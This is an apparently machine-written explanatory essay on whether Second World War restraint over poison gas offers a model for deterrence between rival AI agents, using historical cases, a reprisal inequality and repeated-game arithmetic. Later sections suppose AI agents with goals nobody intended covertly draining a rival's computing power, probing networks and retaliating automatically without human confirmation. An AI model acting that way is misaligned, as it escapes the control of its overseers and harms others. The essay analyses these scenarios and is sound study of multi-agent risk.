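# Where the Second World War reprisal-restraint analogy breaks down for rival AI systems

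## What was held back in the Second World War, and what is being compared with it?

During the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them on one another's armies or cities. Historians usually explain this partly by each side's fear that the other would answer gas with gas. Such an answer would have been a reprisal, a harmful act that punishes an enemy for breaching a limit and discourages another breach. It would also have been a reply in kind, because it would have used the same weapon. Here, a limit is a line such as "no gas" that both sides recognise and keep, whether or not they have agreed on it in words, and restraint means not using a weapon that one could use.

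If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems had conflicting goals and could harm one another, they might hold back for the same reason as the wartime powers. Whether they would depends on what those powers did and how closely the AI systems would resemble them.

### One limit that held and two that fell

Large-scale gas warfare began near the Belgian town of Ypres on 22 April 1915, when German troops released chlorine from pressurised canisters along a front of about five miles. Commanders wanted to break the trench deadlock. According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, gas did not do so, but armies went on to use it in nearly every large battle, and it made up a growing share of their munitions. *Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review, gives totals for the First World War of about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million non-fatal casualties.

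Governments responded with a treaty, the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), usually known as the Geneva Protocol. Its parties accepted a ban on the use of poison gas in war and extended it to bacteriological weapons, but they did not promise to stop making or storing either. Many war gases also had commercial uses, and a French delegate to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had argued in 1920 that the manufacture of gas would be harder to control than that of guns.

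The parties also bound themselves only "as between themselves". The chemical-weapons historian Zanders (2025) concludes from this phrase, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, that the treaty works as a contract, so a party attacked with gas may answer with gas, and that it doesn't protect those outside it, such as a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined. (Under the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons, each state commits itself separately and remains bound whatever anyone else does.) So in 1939 the law in effect banned only first use, meaning the act that breaks a limit both sides had been keeping, and a reply in kind remained lawful.

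Britain and Germany confirmed this arrangement as their war began. On 3 September 1939 the British and French governments declared that they would abide by the Protocol and would ask Germany for the same assurance. They also promised to bombard only military objectives and to obey the existing rules on submarines, but reserved the right to act as they thought fit if the enemy did not do the same (*Anglo-French Pledge*, 1939). The British Foreign Secretary told Parliament that Germany had replied through the Swiss minister in London. Germany would observe the Protocol for the duration of the war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if its enemy infringed it (Hansard, *War and Civilians German Declarations*, 1939). A minister later dated Germany's assurance to 8 September and said that it still stood (Hansard, 1941).

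Neither side relied on these promises enough to stop preparing. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) records that governments expected gas warfare and put considerable effort into getting ready for it. The Royal Air Force enlarged its stock of gas bombs in 1943 and 1944 and listed German cities to attack if Germany used gas first, according to the historian Richard Overy's review of *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a book on Allied gas policy. The United States had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, but Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that the Allies would use gas only in retaliation. There were accidents and isolated incidents, but no gas campaign between these powers followed.

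States did use gas against people who could not retaliate with it. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1936, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered prisoners with it in its extermination camps.

Two other limits broke down in the same war, between the same enemies. Rules that the major powers had reaffirmed in 1936 barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people aboard. On the first evening of the war with Britain, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, against orders, and 112 people died. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from the following spring. The limit on bombing cities lasted longer. Hitler had promised Roosevelt that his air force would attack only military objectives as long as opposing air forces did too, a condition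 much like the one in the gas pledge. On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot their targets east of London and hit the city. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, about a hundred aircraft set out for Berlin, and the exchange of reprisals that followed ended the limit.

Legro chose these three cases because they come from the same war, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain why one limit lasted and two did not. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain it either, since that threat was present in all three cases. Overy calls it a paradox that this fear seems to have protected cities from gas but not from high explosive. The bombing case also shows that a reprisal can end the limit it was meant to enforce.

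### Deterrence by punishment

To deter someone is to discourage an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. The two main ways to do this are deterrence by denial, in which the defender makes the act likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, in which the defender leaves the act possible but promises to hurt whoever commits it. In 1939 Britain and Germany each had gas masks, which deter by denial, and stockpiles of gas bombs, which deter by punishment.

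The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how threats of this kind work in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Armies take or hold things by using brute force, but the power to hurt is most useful while its owner withholds it. Schelling's example is the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack. A hundred million deaths would not stop missiles already on their way, so the threat has to influence whoever is deciding whether to launch beforehand.

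Fear of punishment would stop a commander in 1940 from using gas first only if he believed that his victim would still have gas, and aircraft or guns to deliver it, after the first attack. He would also have to believe that the victim would know whom to hit, would choose to hit back even though a reply would undo none of the damage, and would hit something he cared about. Schelling adds that the threat must come with an assurance that the victim will not use gas if the commander doesn't. If he expects a gas attack whatever he does, the threat gives him no reason to hold back.

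Ethiopia lacked the means to retaliate. A victim may also have the means but not the will, which is much the same from the attacker's side. In May 1940 British bombers raided Mönchengladbach, and Germany did not retaliate, though it had bombers. Hitler reportedly attributed the raids to someone losing his head during the Battle of France. The British offensive continued, with official approval from 15 May.

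Schelling also writes that a threat can work only on an opponent that "can feel pain or has something to lose". He gives the example of a driver who can scare another driver off the road by threatening a collision, but can't do the same to a vehicle with nobody in it. Because having something to lose is enough to meet this condition, a threat can influence a machine that feels nothing, provided the machine has goals that retaliation would set back and takes that prospect into account.

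### Rival AI systems

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing trades, with limited human direction. Rival AI systems are AI agents that can harm one another and have conflicting goals, either their own or those of the people or states they act for. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" for cases in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way. They also point out that even perfectly obedient agents can fight if their owners are at odds.

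Talk of deterrence and AI can run together three quite different situations.

In one version of the comparison, AI systems act for states. A government might let an agent conduct cyberattacks or decide when to answer one. The government still has cities, armies and a population, so a reprisal has the same kinds of targets as in 1940, but who makes the decision, and how quickly, has changed.

AI systems might also act on goals that no government gave them and that their developers may not have intended. Such a system has no population to protect. Whether anyone could punish it depends on its goals, which may be hard to find out.

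The remaining possibility is that states threaten each other's AI projects, for instance by warning that they will sabotage a rival's data centres if its research goes past some point. The AI is then the target, and governments make the decisions on both sides, as they did in 1939. The difficulties are closer to those of ordinary deterrence between states.

An argument that is sound for one of these can fail for another. For example, faster decisions are a serious worry when an agent controls the reply, but much less so when two cabinets are arguing about a data centre. Most of what follows concerns AI systems that act for states and those that act on their own goals.

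Conflict between such systems on anything like the scale of a gas war is hypothetical. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, although some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars or recommending actions to commanders in battle. The scenario extrapolates from these uses to more capable agents with more authority, whose owners are enemies. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about systems nobody has built, and some of their features could turn out quite differently.

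### What one war can prove

The gas case proves that restraint is possible, because two states that both had gas kept a limit on its use for more than five years of a war for survival. It also provides a list of circumstances that may have helped. It cannot show how often the limit would have lasted if the war were repeated, and because the circumstances all occurred together, it cannot show which of them mattered. Comparing gas with submarines and bombing narrows the possible explanations a little, but the three limits differed from one another in many ways at once. Anyone who argues from gas to AI therefore has to assume that the circumstances that mattered in the 1940s would also be present between AI systems, and has to check that assumption one circumstance at a time.

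Within months of Hiroshima, some observers made a similar argument about the atomic bomb, taking comfort in the idea that if belligerents had refrained from using gas, they might refrain from using the bomb too. Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, had turned to nuclear strategy within days of the bombing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013). He rejected the comparison in his chapter on military policy in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), whose preliminary draft is dated 15 February 1946.

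He first objected that the recent war "presents only a single case". He thought this was weak evidence about the next war, even for gas.

He then argued that the weapons differed enormously in military usefulness. Carrying gas left a bomber with less room for high explosives or incendiaries, which military planners were convinced worked at least as well. Both sides had masks and decontamination units to blunt a gas attack, but nothing comparable existed against an atomic bomb. Neither side wanted the blame for breaking the Protocol when the breach "promised no particular military advantage". He thought the atomic bomb could hardly fail to be decisive. Edwin Borchard, an American scholar of international law, made the same point. He accepted that mutual fear had deterred the use of gas but called it "no analogy for the atom bomb", because the temptation to gain a conclusive advantage by using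 the bomb early would be too strong.

Brodie then described how a limit on atomic bombs would fail once a war had started. One side would see its ability to use the bomb declining and would feel pressure to use it while it could. Each side would also fear that the other was about to strike, and might strike first for that reason. He doubted that fear of retaliation could be too weak to prevent a war yet strong enough to keep the two sides from using the bomb.

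Gas fits that description, since fear of it did not prevent the war but may well have helped keep gas out of the fighting. Brodie could answer that this was possible only because gas added so little to what armies already had that they gave up almost nothing by leaving it out. He still supported deterrence by punishment, and wanted the United States to guarantee its ability to reply in kind, hoping the prospect would stop wars from starting. But he doubted that a limit would survive during a major war.

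Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, but no two of them have fought an all-out war against each other, which was the case Brodie had in mind. Whether restraint would hold in such a war is therefore still unsettled. Brodie was right that poison gas and the atomic bomb differ, but restraint may hold even where a precedent does not fit.

His objection about the single case applies equally to AI. Whether his objection about usefulness applies depends on what a rival system would gain by striking first. If the gain were small, as it was for gas in 1939, the wartime record would be some guide. If a first strike could completely disable the other side, AI conflict would look more like the atomic war Brodie feared, and the victim might be unable to retaliate.

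## Which conditions kept gas out of the war in Europe?

Scholars have offered four main explanations for why gas stayed out of the fighting. Each side may have feared reprisal. Gas may have been too slow to prepare, and too weak against troops with masks, to be worth using. A moral and legal norm may have ruled it out. The armed services may not have wanted it. Most scholars accept more than one of these explanations and disagree about which mattered most.

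### Fear of a reprisal

The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, and the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon examined this deterrence in a 1984 article. Churchill publicly declared in 1942 that Britain would answer gas with gas, and Roosevelt made a similar declaration in 1943. According to the Harvard biochemist Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, they threatened heavy attacks on or near centres of population, a much more severe threat than retaliation on the battlefield.

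Some German testimony suggests that fear of retaliation restrained Germany. Hermann Göring, who had commanded the air force, told his interrogators at Nuremberg that Germany had not used gas against the Normandy landings because it expected a gas attack in return to paralyse its transport, which still relied heavily on horses. *The Proliferation of Chemical Weapons* (Weekly, 1989), a study by an officer at the US Army War College, reports this testimony, draws on earlier histories, and ranks fear of retaliation above every other restraint. A prisoner's account after losing a war is weak evidence of what his side was thinking in June 1944, though the specific detail about horses makes this one somewhat more credible.

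When German flying bombs began to hit London in the summer of 1944, Churchill's staff considered responding with gas, but Britain did not use it. In Weekly's account, the Joint Planning Staff advised against it mainly because it would probably start gas warfare across Europe. In a minute of 6 July, Churchill wrote that he would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, and told his staff to have the matter studied again by sensible people and not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists".

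The trouble, again, is that the same sort of threat did not save cities from ordinary bombs.

The last months of the war are also hard to explain by fear of retaliation. Germany's leaders then faced defeat, and many of them death, whatever they did, so they had less to lose from a gas attack. Yet Legro found that the Germans became more careful. In February 1945 the high command ordered its forces to move gas stocks out of the Allies' path instead of destroying them, in case a release of gas gave the enemy a pretext, and it gave the stocks priority for scarce transport. After an accident in April at a depot in central Germany contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around, the armed forces suggested telling the Allies where the remaining sites were, but Hitler refused. Weekly argues that starting a gas war would by then have been suicidal, given the state of German defences. That may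 have mattered more to officers who expected to outlive the regime than to Hitler.

The cases in which states did use gas fit the fear explanation, since neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind, but they also fit the explanation that states used gas where it worked best. Meselson points out that the troops attacked there lacked gas masks, at least at first, as did those attacked in Yemen in the 1960s and in Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. Separating the two explanations would require a war in which the army attacked had masks but no gas, or gas but no masks, and none of these wars was like that.

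### Low value and slow preparation

Meselson calls the threat of retaliation in kind "an inadequate explanation". He thinks military scepticism came first, and that leaders seldom had to weigh a reprisal because their staffs seldom proposed using gas.

His argument starts from the amount of gas an attack needs. In a light wind and fairly stable air, it takes about one ton of the nerve agent sarin, or five tons of mustard gas, to cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across an open square kilometre. (Mustard gas blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs; nerve agents can kill within minutes.) Weather and terrain can change the amount by a factor of ten or more. Against unprotected soldiers, gas is often as effective as the same weight of high explosive, and much more effective if they are in foxholes. But a properly fitted mask protects the eyes and lungs completely. Once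 troops have masks and protective clothing, an equal weight of explosive does far more harm, and there is no comparable protection against blast or bullets. Gas also can't destroy a tank or a gun.

Evidence from the First World War supports his view fairly well. By Meselson's figures, gas caused about 3 per cent of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front, and the official British history concluded that it "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". By 1939 Britain had issued over 38 million masks to its civilians, and Germany issued some 28 million to its own. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators at the end of the war that the Germans had not thought gas useful compared with other munitions.

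Neither side was ready for a gas war at the outset. According to Weekly, Britain began with a small quantity of mustard gas, and German stocks were limited too. By mid-1943 German factories could produce up to 12,000 tons of toxic agents a month, but by then the Allies also had large stocks. This suggests that a shortage of gas limited its large-scale use in 1939 and 1940, and that the enemy's stocks discouraged it later.

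The low value of gas is easy to overstate. Legro found that all the participants in the war thought it militarily significant. A British review of 1939 expected chemical troops to be used more in the next war than in the last one. Ochsner himself argued that when both sides are equally prepared, the attacker has the advantage, because he chooses the time, place and scale, while the defender can't keep his troops constantly masked and ready. Gas might have changed the result of some operations, according to Weekly, including the British evacuation from Dunkirk.

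Even the advice Churchill received in 1944 is open to two readings. Weekly says the planners feared a general gas war. Meselson quotes their conclusion that gas attacks were unlikely to be more effective than high explosive. Legro adds that the chiefs of staff, led by the Royal Air Force, did not want to give up bomb loads they trusted. The planners could easily have held all these views at once, and if they did, the episode doesn't show which one was decisive.

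### A norm against gas

Before the war, many people thought gas was wrong in a way that other weapons were not. The treaty drafted at the 1922 Washington arms conference described it as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, recommended a complete ban, although the planned share of gas in that army's artillery shells had risen to a fifth. The treaty never took effect because France objected to a separate article on submarines. The political scientist Richard Price made the best-known case for the importance of this norm in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997).

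Legro mentions that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people still considered using gas for the same task illegitimate. The norm against gas therefore did not simply depend on how much suffering a weapon caused. Fear of reprisal doesn't explain this difference well, and neither does military value, since gas would also have worked.

But governments had also condemned the bombing of civilians and had signed rules protecting merchant ships, and neither norm lasted. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol before it used gas in Ethiopia. Churchill doesn't seem to have thought gas unthinkable when he wrote his minute of July 1944, though the insult in it suggests he believed some of his officers did.

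A recent statistical study has not settled the question. In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar compared norms with strategic deterrence as explanations for the decline of chemical warfare between states during the twentieth century, and concluded that a powerful norm of non-use was the more convincing explanation. Allison and Herzog (2019) replied in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* that the data contained inaccuracies and that other explanations might account for the result. They also noted that people still use chemical weapons disturbingly often in settings the original article left out, where the norm may be weaker.

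Allison and Herzog seem right to ask for more evidence before anyone credits the norm. A downward trend over a century could come from a stronger norm or from more armies owning masks. A result about the average war would also be weak evidence about one particular war between two well-armed states.

More than one condition may have kept gas out of the war in Europe. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists taboos, lack of benefit, norms and deterrence as restraints on chemical weapons and describes them as often reinforcing one another. For instance, an army that expects no benefit from gas gives up little by respecting a norm against it. The study also reports a growing number of chemical attacks since 2012, so the combination can fail.

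### What the armed services wanted

Every war produces accidents that look like breaches of a limit. In Legro's own explanation, how an armed service interprets them depends on its military culture, meaning its beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favours a weapon will treat an enemy's accident as deliberate and press for a reply, while one that dislikes the weapon will accept excuses and keep the matter quiet.

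His main example of the first pattern is the stray German raid on London of 24 August 1940, which Britain answered by bombing Berlin. The raid killed four people and did little damage, so it hardly looked like the start of a campaign. Britain may also have known from intercepted signals that Hitler had forbidden raids on the city, though the evidence for that is thin. In July, Churchill had already shown interest in attacking Berlin, with a planning date of 1 September. The Royal Air Force had promoted strategic bombing since the First World War, and its former chief, Hugh Trenchard, had estimated that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. Hitler was furious with the crews who had hit London and sent them to the infantry.

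British officials handled reports of gas in almost the opposite way. Late in 1940 the War Office heard from the Middle East that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. The local commander proposed threatening to reply in kind, but the War Office refused and told him not to publicize any Italian use. In 1942 reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, and the army thought it best to ignore them. In December 1943 a German raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Weekly gives 83 dead and 617 injured by the gas, while Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the news. When they could no longer hide the gas, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

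German officers were just as reluctant to treat gas incidents as provocations. Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo in September 1939 used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that the Polish leadership hadn't ordered it, a guess that was correct but based mostly on hope, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, but took the matter no further.

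The German and British submarine services differed in a similar way. The German captain who sank the *Athenia* had trained to hunt merchant shipping, and he attacked on a clear evening. Three months later the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it. The British navy did not train its submariners to attack merchant ships, and the first vessel a British submarine sank by mistake was another British submarine.

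Legro compared his theory with three rivals across seven such episodes. Traditional organisation theory, which predicts that armed services will push for escalation whenever they have routines for using a weapon, is right about three. The other two rivals, which hold that accidents of war are random and that each side's fear of surprise drives it to strike first, are right about two each. Legro's own theory, based on military culture, is right about all seven. This is a good result, but Legro judged both what each culture was and what it predicted, and all the episodes come from the same two countries in the same war.

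Some of Legro's cases also have simpler explanations. Britain probably could not have retaliated against Italy in 1940, and in 1942 it feared that a quarrel over gas would bring Japanese gas attacks on India. Those were good reasons for silence, whatever the army thought of gas. Legro replies that in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan. That is a fair reply, but a gas war in Asia might have spread to Europe just as flying bombs were landing on London.

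Culture is also hard to separate from military value, since German officers disliked gas largely because it clogged supply lines and slowed the fast advances they relied on. *Evaluation of Chemical Warfare Policy Alternatives* (Burt, Nerlich and colleagues, 1977) summarizes the American army's reasons for disliking gas, relying heavily on Frederic Brown's study of restraints in chemical warfare. Many officers found gas unchivalrous, resented its demands on men, money and supplies, and thought of chemical officers as civilian scientists in uniform. In 1920, after lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service's supporters and the chemical industry, Congress made the service permanent over the almost unanimous objections of the army's leaders. Brown concluded that gas was "too technologically demanding and psychologically disquieting" for the military profession to absorb.

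Legro's theory explains why incidents didn't spread, but fear and military value probably count for more in a leader's calculated decision whether to order a gas attack.

### Eight wartime conditions

The four explanations depend on circumstances that one can look for in other conflicts. There are eight of them.

| Condition | What it means | Evidence from the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to reply in kind | After a first attack the victim still has the same sort of weapon and can deliver it. | By December 1941 Britain had enough gas, in stock or in production, to retaliate on land and from the air. |
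| Exposure | The attacker has something it values within reach of a reply. | German fear of gas attack grew after 1943, as Allied bombers came to dominate the air over Germany. |
| Small gain from first use | Breaking the limit would not win much. | In 1917 and 1918 Germany had mustard gas for over a year before the Allies did, with no evident effect on the course of battle. |
| Costly preparation | Large-scale use takes time, money and capacity that other weapons need. | The United States opened 13 new plants for chemical agents within three years of the start of the war. |
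| Plain limit | Both sides can easily tell whether someone has crossed the line. | "No gas" needed little interpretation, but historians still dispute whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were defended cities, which bombers could lawfully attack. |
| Known author | The victim can find out who broke the limit. | When Churchill promised Stalin a reply to any German gas attack on the Soviets, many British officers objected that they could not check Soviet claims. |
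| Time and control | Leaders can find out what happened before they reply, and their forces obey them. | At Anzio in Italy a German shell released gas from an Allied dump. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. |
| Reluctant organisations | The services that would use the weapon do not want to. | In 1942 the chiefs of staff made Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding delete a call for mustard gas attacks on Germany from an article. |

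Deterrence depends on whether the attacker believes the victim can retaliate in kind. Germany had nerve agents and wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. In May 1943 the chemical warfare expert Otto Ambros told Hitler that Britain and the United States probably had them and could outproduce Germany. The Allies had none and learned of the German ones only in April 1945, so German restraint may have rested partly on a mistake that better information would have corrected.

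The two limits that failed, on bombing cities and on submarine warfare, suggest which conditions mattered. Britain and Germany could both bomb, and both had cities within reach, so exposure and the ability to reply in kind were not enough to protect cities. The bombing limit lacked a plain line like the one Schelling saw in "no gas", and the British organisation responsible for bombing was not reluctant to do it. In the submarine war exposure was unequal, because Britain depended on sea trade far more than Germany did. These failures don't rule out any condition, but the threat of a reply seems to have needed other conditions to support it.

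### The reprisal inequality

Several of the conditions fit into one comparison. Someone thinking of breaking a limit expects a gain, G, after subtracting the cost of preparation. Against it stands the loss, L, that a reprisal would cause, multiplied by three chances: a, that the victim notices the breach and traces it to its author; s, that the victim's means of reply survive the attack; and w, that the victim decides to use them. First use does not pay if

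G < a × s × w × L

Each chance depends on the steps before it, so w is the chance that a victim who knows the culprit and still has the weapons will reply. A known attacker and a clear limit raise a, the ability to reply in kind raises s, and exposure to a reply raises L. G stays low when first use gains little and takes a lot of preparation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker would gain 10 units from a first attack, by whatever measure it uses, and lose 40 from a reprisal. If a = 0.95, s = 0.9 and w = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 40, or about 27.4, well above 10, so the attacker has reason to hold back. If the victim would have trouble identifying the attacker and a falls to 0.3, the expected loss drops to about 8.6. First use is then worthwhile, although the victim is just as able and willing to retaliate. With the other numbers fixed, the break-even value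 of a is about 0.35.

Because the chances multiply, the threat is ineffective if any of them is near zero, even if L is large. Ethiopia had no means of retaliating, so s was close to zero for Italy. Germany did not retaliate for the British raids of May 1940, which is a case of low w.

The inequality omits what the attacker expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose it thinks there is a chance p that its rival will strike first anyway, doing damage D, and that striking now would prevent this. Restraint then requires G + p × D to be smaller than a × s × w × L. In the example, with D = 40 and p = 0.5, the left side is 30 and restraint fails even when a is 0.95. The advantage of surprise that Ochsner described made this a real danger with gas. In 1942 Churchill was convinced that the Germans were about to use gas on the eastern front, but he threatened to retaliate rather than striking first.

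The right-hand side also leaves out norms, which could be added as a further penalty for first use, made up of shame, lost allies or trouble at home. In the example with a = 0.3, an extra penalty of 2 would be enough to restore restraint. But norms may also work earlier, by keeping people from considering an option at all, and an added term does not capture that effect.

The inequality's largest omission is organisations, because it treats each side as one person making one choice. It therefore leaves out accidents, which nobody chooses, as well as time and control. It also gives a misleading picture of reluctant organisations. When British officials suppressed reports of gas, they lowered w, at least for small or doubtful breaches. By the inequality alone, that should have tempted someone to use a little gas to test the response. Restraint held anyway, most likely because German officers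 weren't looking for an opportunity.

Hitler may have come close to using gas. Weekly repeats a report that he once speculated at a conference about using it to stop the Soviet army, on the theory that the Western powers would tolerate this if the victims were Russians. In terms of the inequality, he was guessing that w was low in the east. Nobody voiced agreement, and he dropped the subject. Weekly attributes the silence to fear of the consequences, but generals who already disliked gas would also have had little reason to speak up.

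## Does restraint last when decisions take seconds or less?

During the war, officials who doubted or buried reports of gas use had days or weeks to do so. Software can detect an event and respond within a fraction of a second, so two rival AI systems could trade several rounds of attack and reply before a person had read the first report. This speed supports restraint by giving the side that attacks first less time to profit from surprise, but it also undermines restraint because the victim has less time to discover that the attack was an accident or never happened.

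### What slowness allowed

Time and control was one of the eight wartime conditions, and the documents that Legro cites show how much time leaders had. A German army's list of soldiers with mustard wounds in the Soviet Union is dated 1 July 1941, and the bulletin analysing the incidents came out six weeks later, on 12 August. That summer the Soviet Union captured a German manual on the offensive use of gas and accused Germany of preparing to use it. Germany replied through its official news agency that the manual was a training guide, which the Geneva Protocol allowed. The British planners' memorandum on gas is dated 27 July 1944, three weeks after Churchill asked for a new study.

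These leaders lost little by waiting because, as Legro notes, gas was not a weapon its owner had to use at once or lose. An army that spent six weeks on an inquiry still had its stocks at the end. Using gas in an offensive would also have required central control, which didn't suit a German army that normally let field commanders decide how to carry out their orders. The need for central control probably made it harder for a local commander to start a gas war on his own authority.

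Slow chains of command also gave people a chance to refuse. Legro cites Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that officers and officials did not carry them out. If Brown is right, the limit on gas held then because Hitler's control over his subordinates failed. An automated system would carry out such an order unless someone had designed it to stop and ask for confirmation.

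Having time to check whether an attack was accidental helps only if leaders want to check. Churchill called for the attack on Berlin the day after the stray raid on London in August 1940, though he had good reason to suspect an accident. When there is no time to check, wanting to makes no difference. Legro mentions the US Army's search of a Sioux village in 1890, when soldiers and villagers both held tightly to their rifles. One rifle went off by accident, and the shooting that followed became known as the Battle of Wounded Knee.

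### Why a faster reply can help

The argument that speed helps restraint last comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. Suppose two rivals decide in every round whether to keep a limit. Each gets R (the reward) in a round when both keep it. A player who breaks it while the other is still keeping it gets T (the temptation), and once both have broken it, each gets P (the punishment). T is larger than R, which is larger than P. Suppose also that each player keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again.

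How much a player cares about the next round, compared with this one, is a weight δ between 0 and 1. An impatient player has a low δ, and so does one who thinks the conflict may end before the next round. A player who breaks the limit gains T − R once and loses R − P in every round after that. Those later losses have a present value of δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), and restraint holds if this is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives

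δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 8, R = 5 and P = 3, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. With δ = 0.5, keeping the limit forever is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 8 + 3 = 11, so a player breaks it. With δ = 0.9, keeping it is worth 50 and breaking it is worth 35.

Shorter rounds raise δ because the next round comes sooner. If a player gives an outcome a year away half the weight of one today, δ is 0.5 for rounds of a year, which is below the threshold. It is about 0.71 for rounds of six months, 0.94 for a month and 0.998 for a day. For rounds of one second, it differs from 1 by about two parts in a hundred million. In laboratory games lasting sixty seconds, people also cooperate more when the experimenter divides the minute into more and shorter stages.

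A cheat gains less when its rival replies sooner. For example, an agent that secretly drains a rival's computing power, at a profit of 24 units a day, gets 24 units if the rival notices after a day but only 1 if the rival notices after an hour.

This argument fails for an attack that does all its damage at once. If a single strike wipes out a rival's data, the attacker gains the same amount whether the reply comes in a second or a week. In this case, shorter rounds make the next round count for more but reduce what is at stake in it, and the two effects cancel. Speed therefore protects a limit against theft or slow sabotage much better than against a knockout blow, which was what worried Brodie.

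### Why speed can destroy cooperation when signals are noisy

The threshold also assumes that each player always knows what the other has done. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) drop this assumption and compare three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes players care more about the future; a shorter period over which actions stay fixed; and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. When players observe each other perfectly, the three changes are equivalent. When they observe each other imperfectly, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but shortening the period or the lag makes it harder if the interest rate is already low.

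In an invented example, two agents have a limit against probing each other's networks, and each watches a meter of unusual traffic that also moves at random. A full day of probing would raise the day's reading by three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the random movement). Each agent retaliates if the day's reading is more than two standard deviations above normal. It therefore retaliates against an innocent rival on 2.3 per cent of days, and against a rival that probes all day with a probability of 84 per cent.

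If both agents act and judge hour by hour, an hour of probing has one twenty-fourth of the effect of a day's probing. The random movement in the reading shrinks only to about a fifth, because it grows with the square root of time. An hour's probing therefore raises the reading by only 0.6 standard deviations. There are also 24 judgments a day instead of one, so each must be stricter to keep mistaken retaliation at 2.3 per cent of days. Under the stricter test, a rival that probes all day has about a 14 per cent chance of facing retaliation. If the agents judge minute by minute, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, barely higher than the risk to an innocent rival.

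The extra risk of retaliation discourages rivals from cheating. In the example, cheating raises that risk by 82 percentage points with daily judgments, but by only about one point with judgments every minute. A looser test would catch more cheats, but it would also punish more innocent rivals, and each reprisal hurts both sides. As the intervals shorten, there may be no setting of the test that both discourages cheating and leaves enough peace to be worth keeping.

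The agents could instead add up the readings and judge them once a day, as before. That works if neither can see the running total. An agent that can see it may cooperate until the afternoon, find that the total happens to be low, and probe in the evening with little risk. Getting information sooner can therefore also do harm, and withholding the readings until the end of the day can restore cooperation.

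All of this applies to breaches that are hard to see. The destruction of a data centre can be detected without a meter, and for breaches that obvious, the earlier argument in favour of speed is the better guide. Large-scale gas attacks were also obvious, but the disputed Soviet reports of 1941 show that small ones were not.

### Counting false alarms

An automated system that frequently checks for attacks has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it makes a million checks a day and raises a false alarm once in every ten million, it will raise one every ten days on average, and more than 200 over a war as long as the one in Europe from 1939 to 1945. If each side answered the first alarm with permanent retaliation, as in the repeated game, the limit would last about ten days on average. For a 90% chance of getting through the whole war without a false alarm, the system would have to raise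 no more than about one in every twenty billion checks.

Most alarms would also be false. If the rival broke the limit once a year and the system always noticed, fewer than 3 alarms in 100 would be genuine. An independent second check that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a thousand would reduce mistakes to about one every 27 years. But the second check takes time, and it adds little if it relies on the same faulty data as the first.

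If striking first could prevent a mistaken attack, a rival that knows about the false alarms would have a reason to strike first even if it had no wish to fight. In the reprisal inequality, p is the chance that the other side will strike whatever one does, and in the earlier example restraint fails once p rises above about 0.43. With one false alarm every ten days, the chance of at least one within a week is about 0.5.

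### The crash of 6 May 2010

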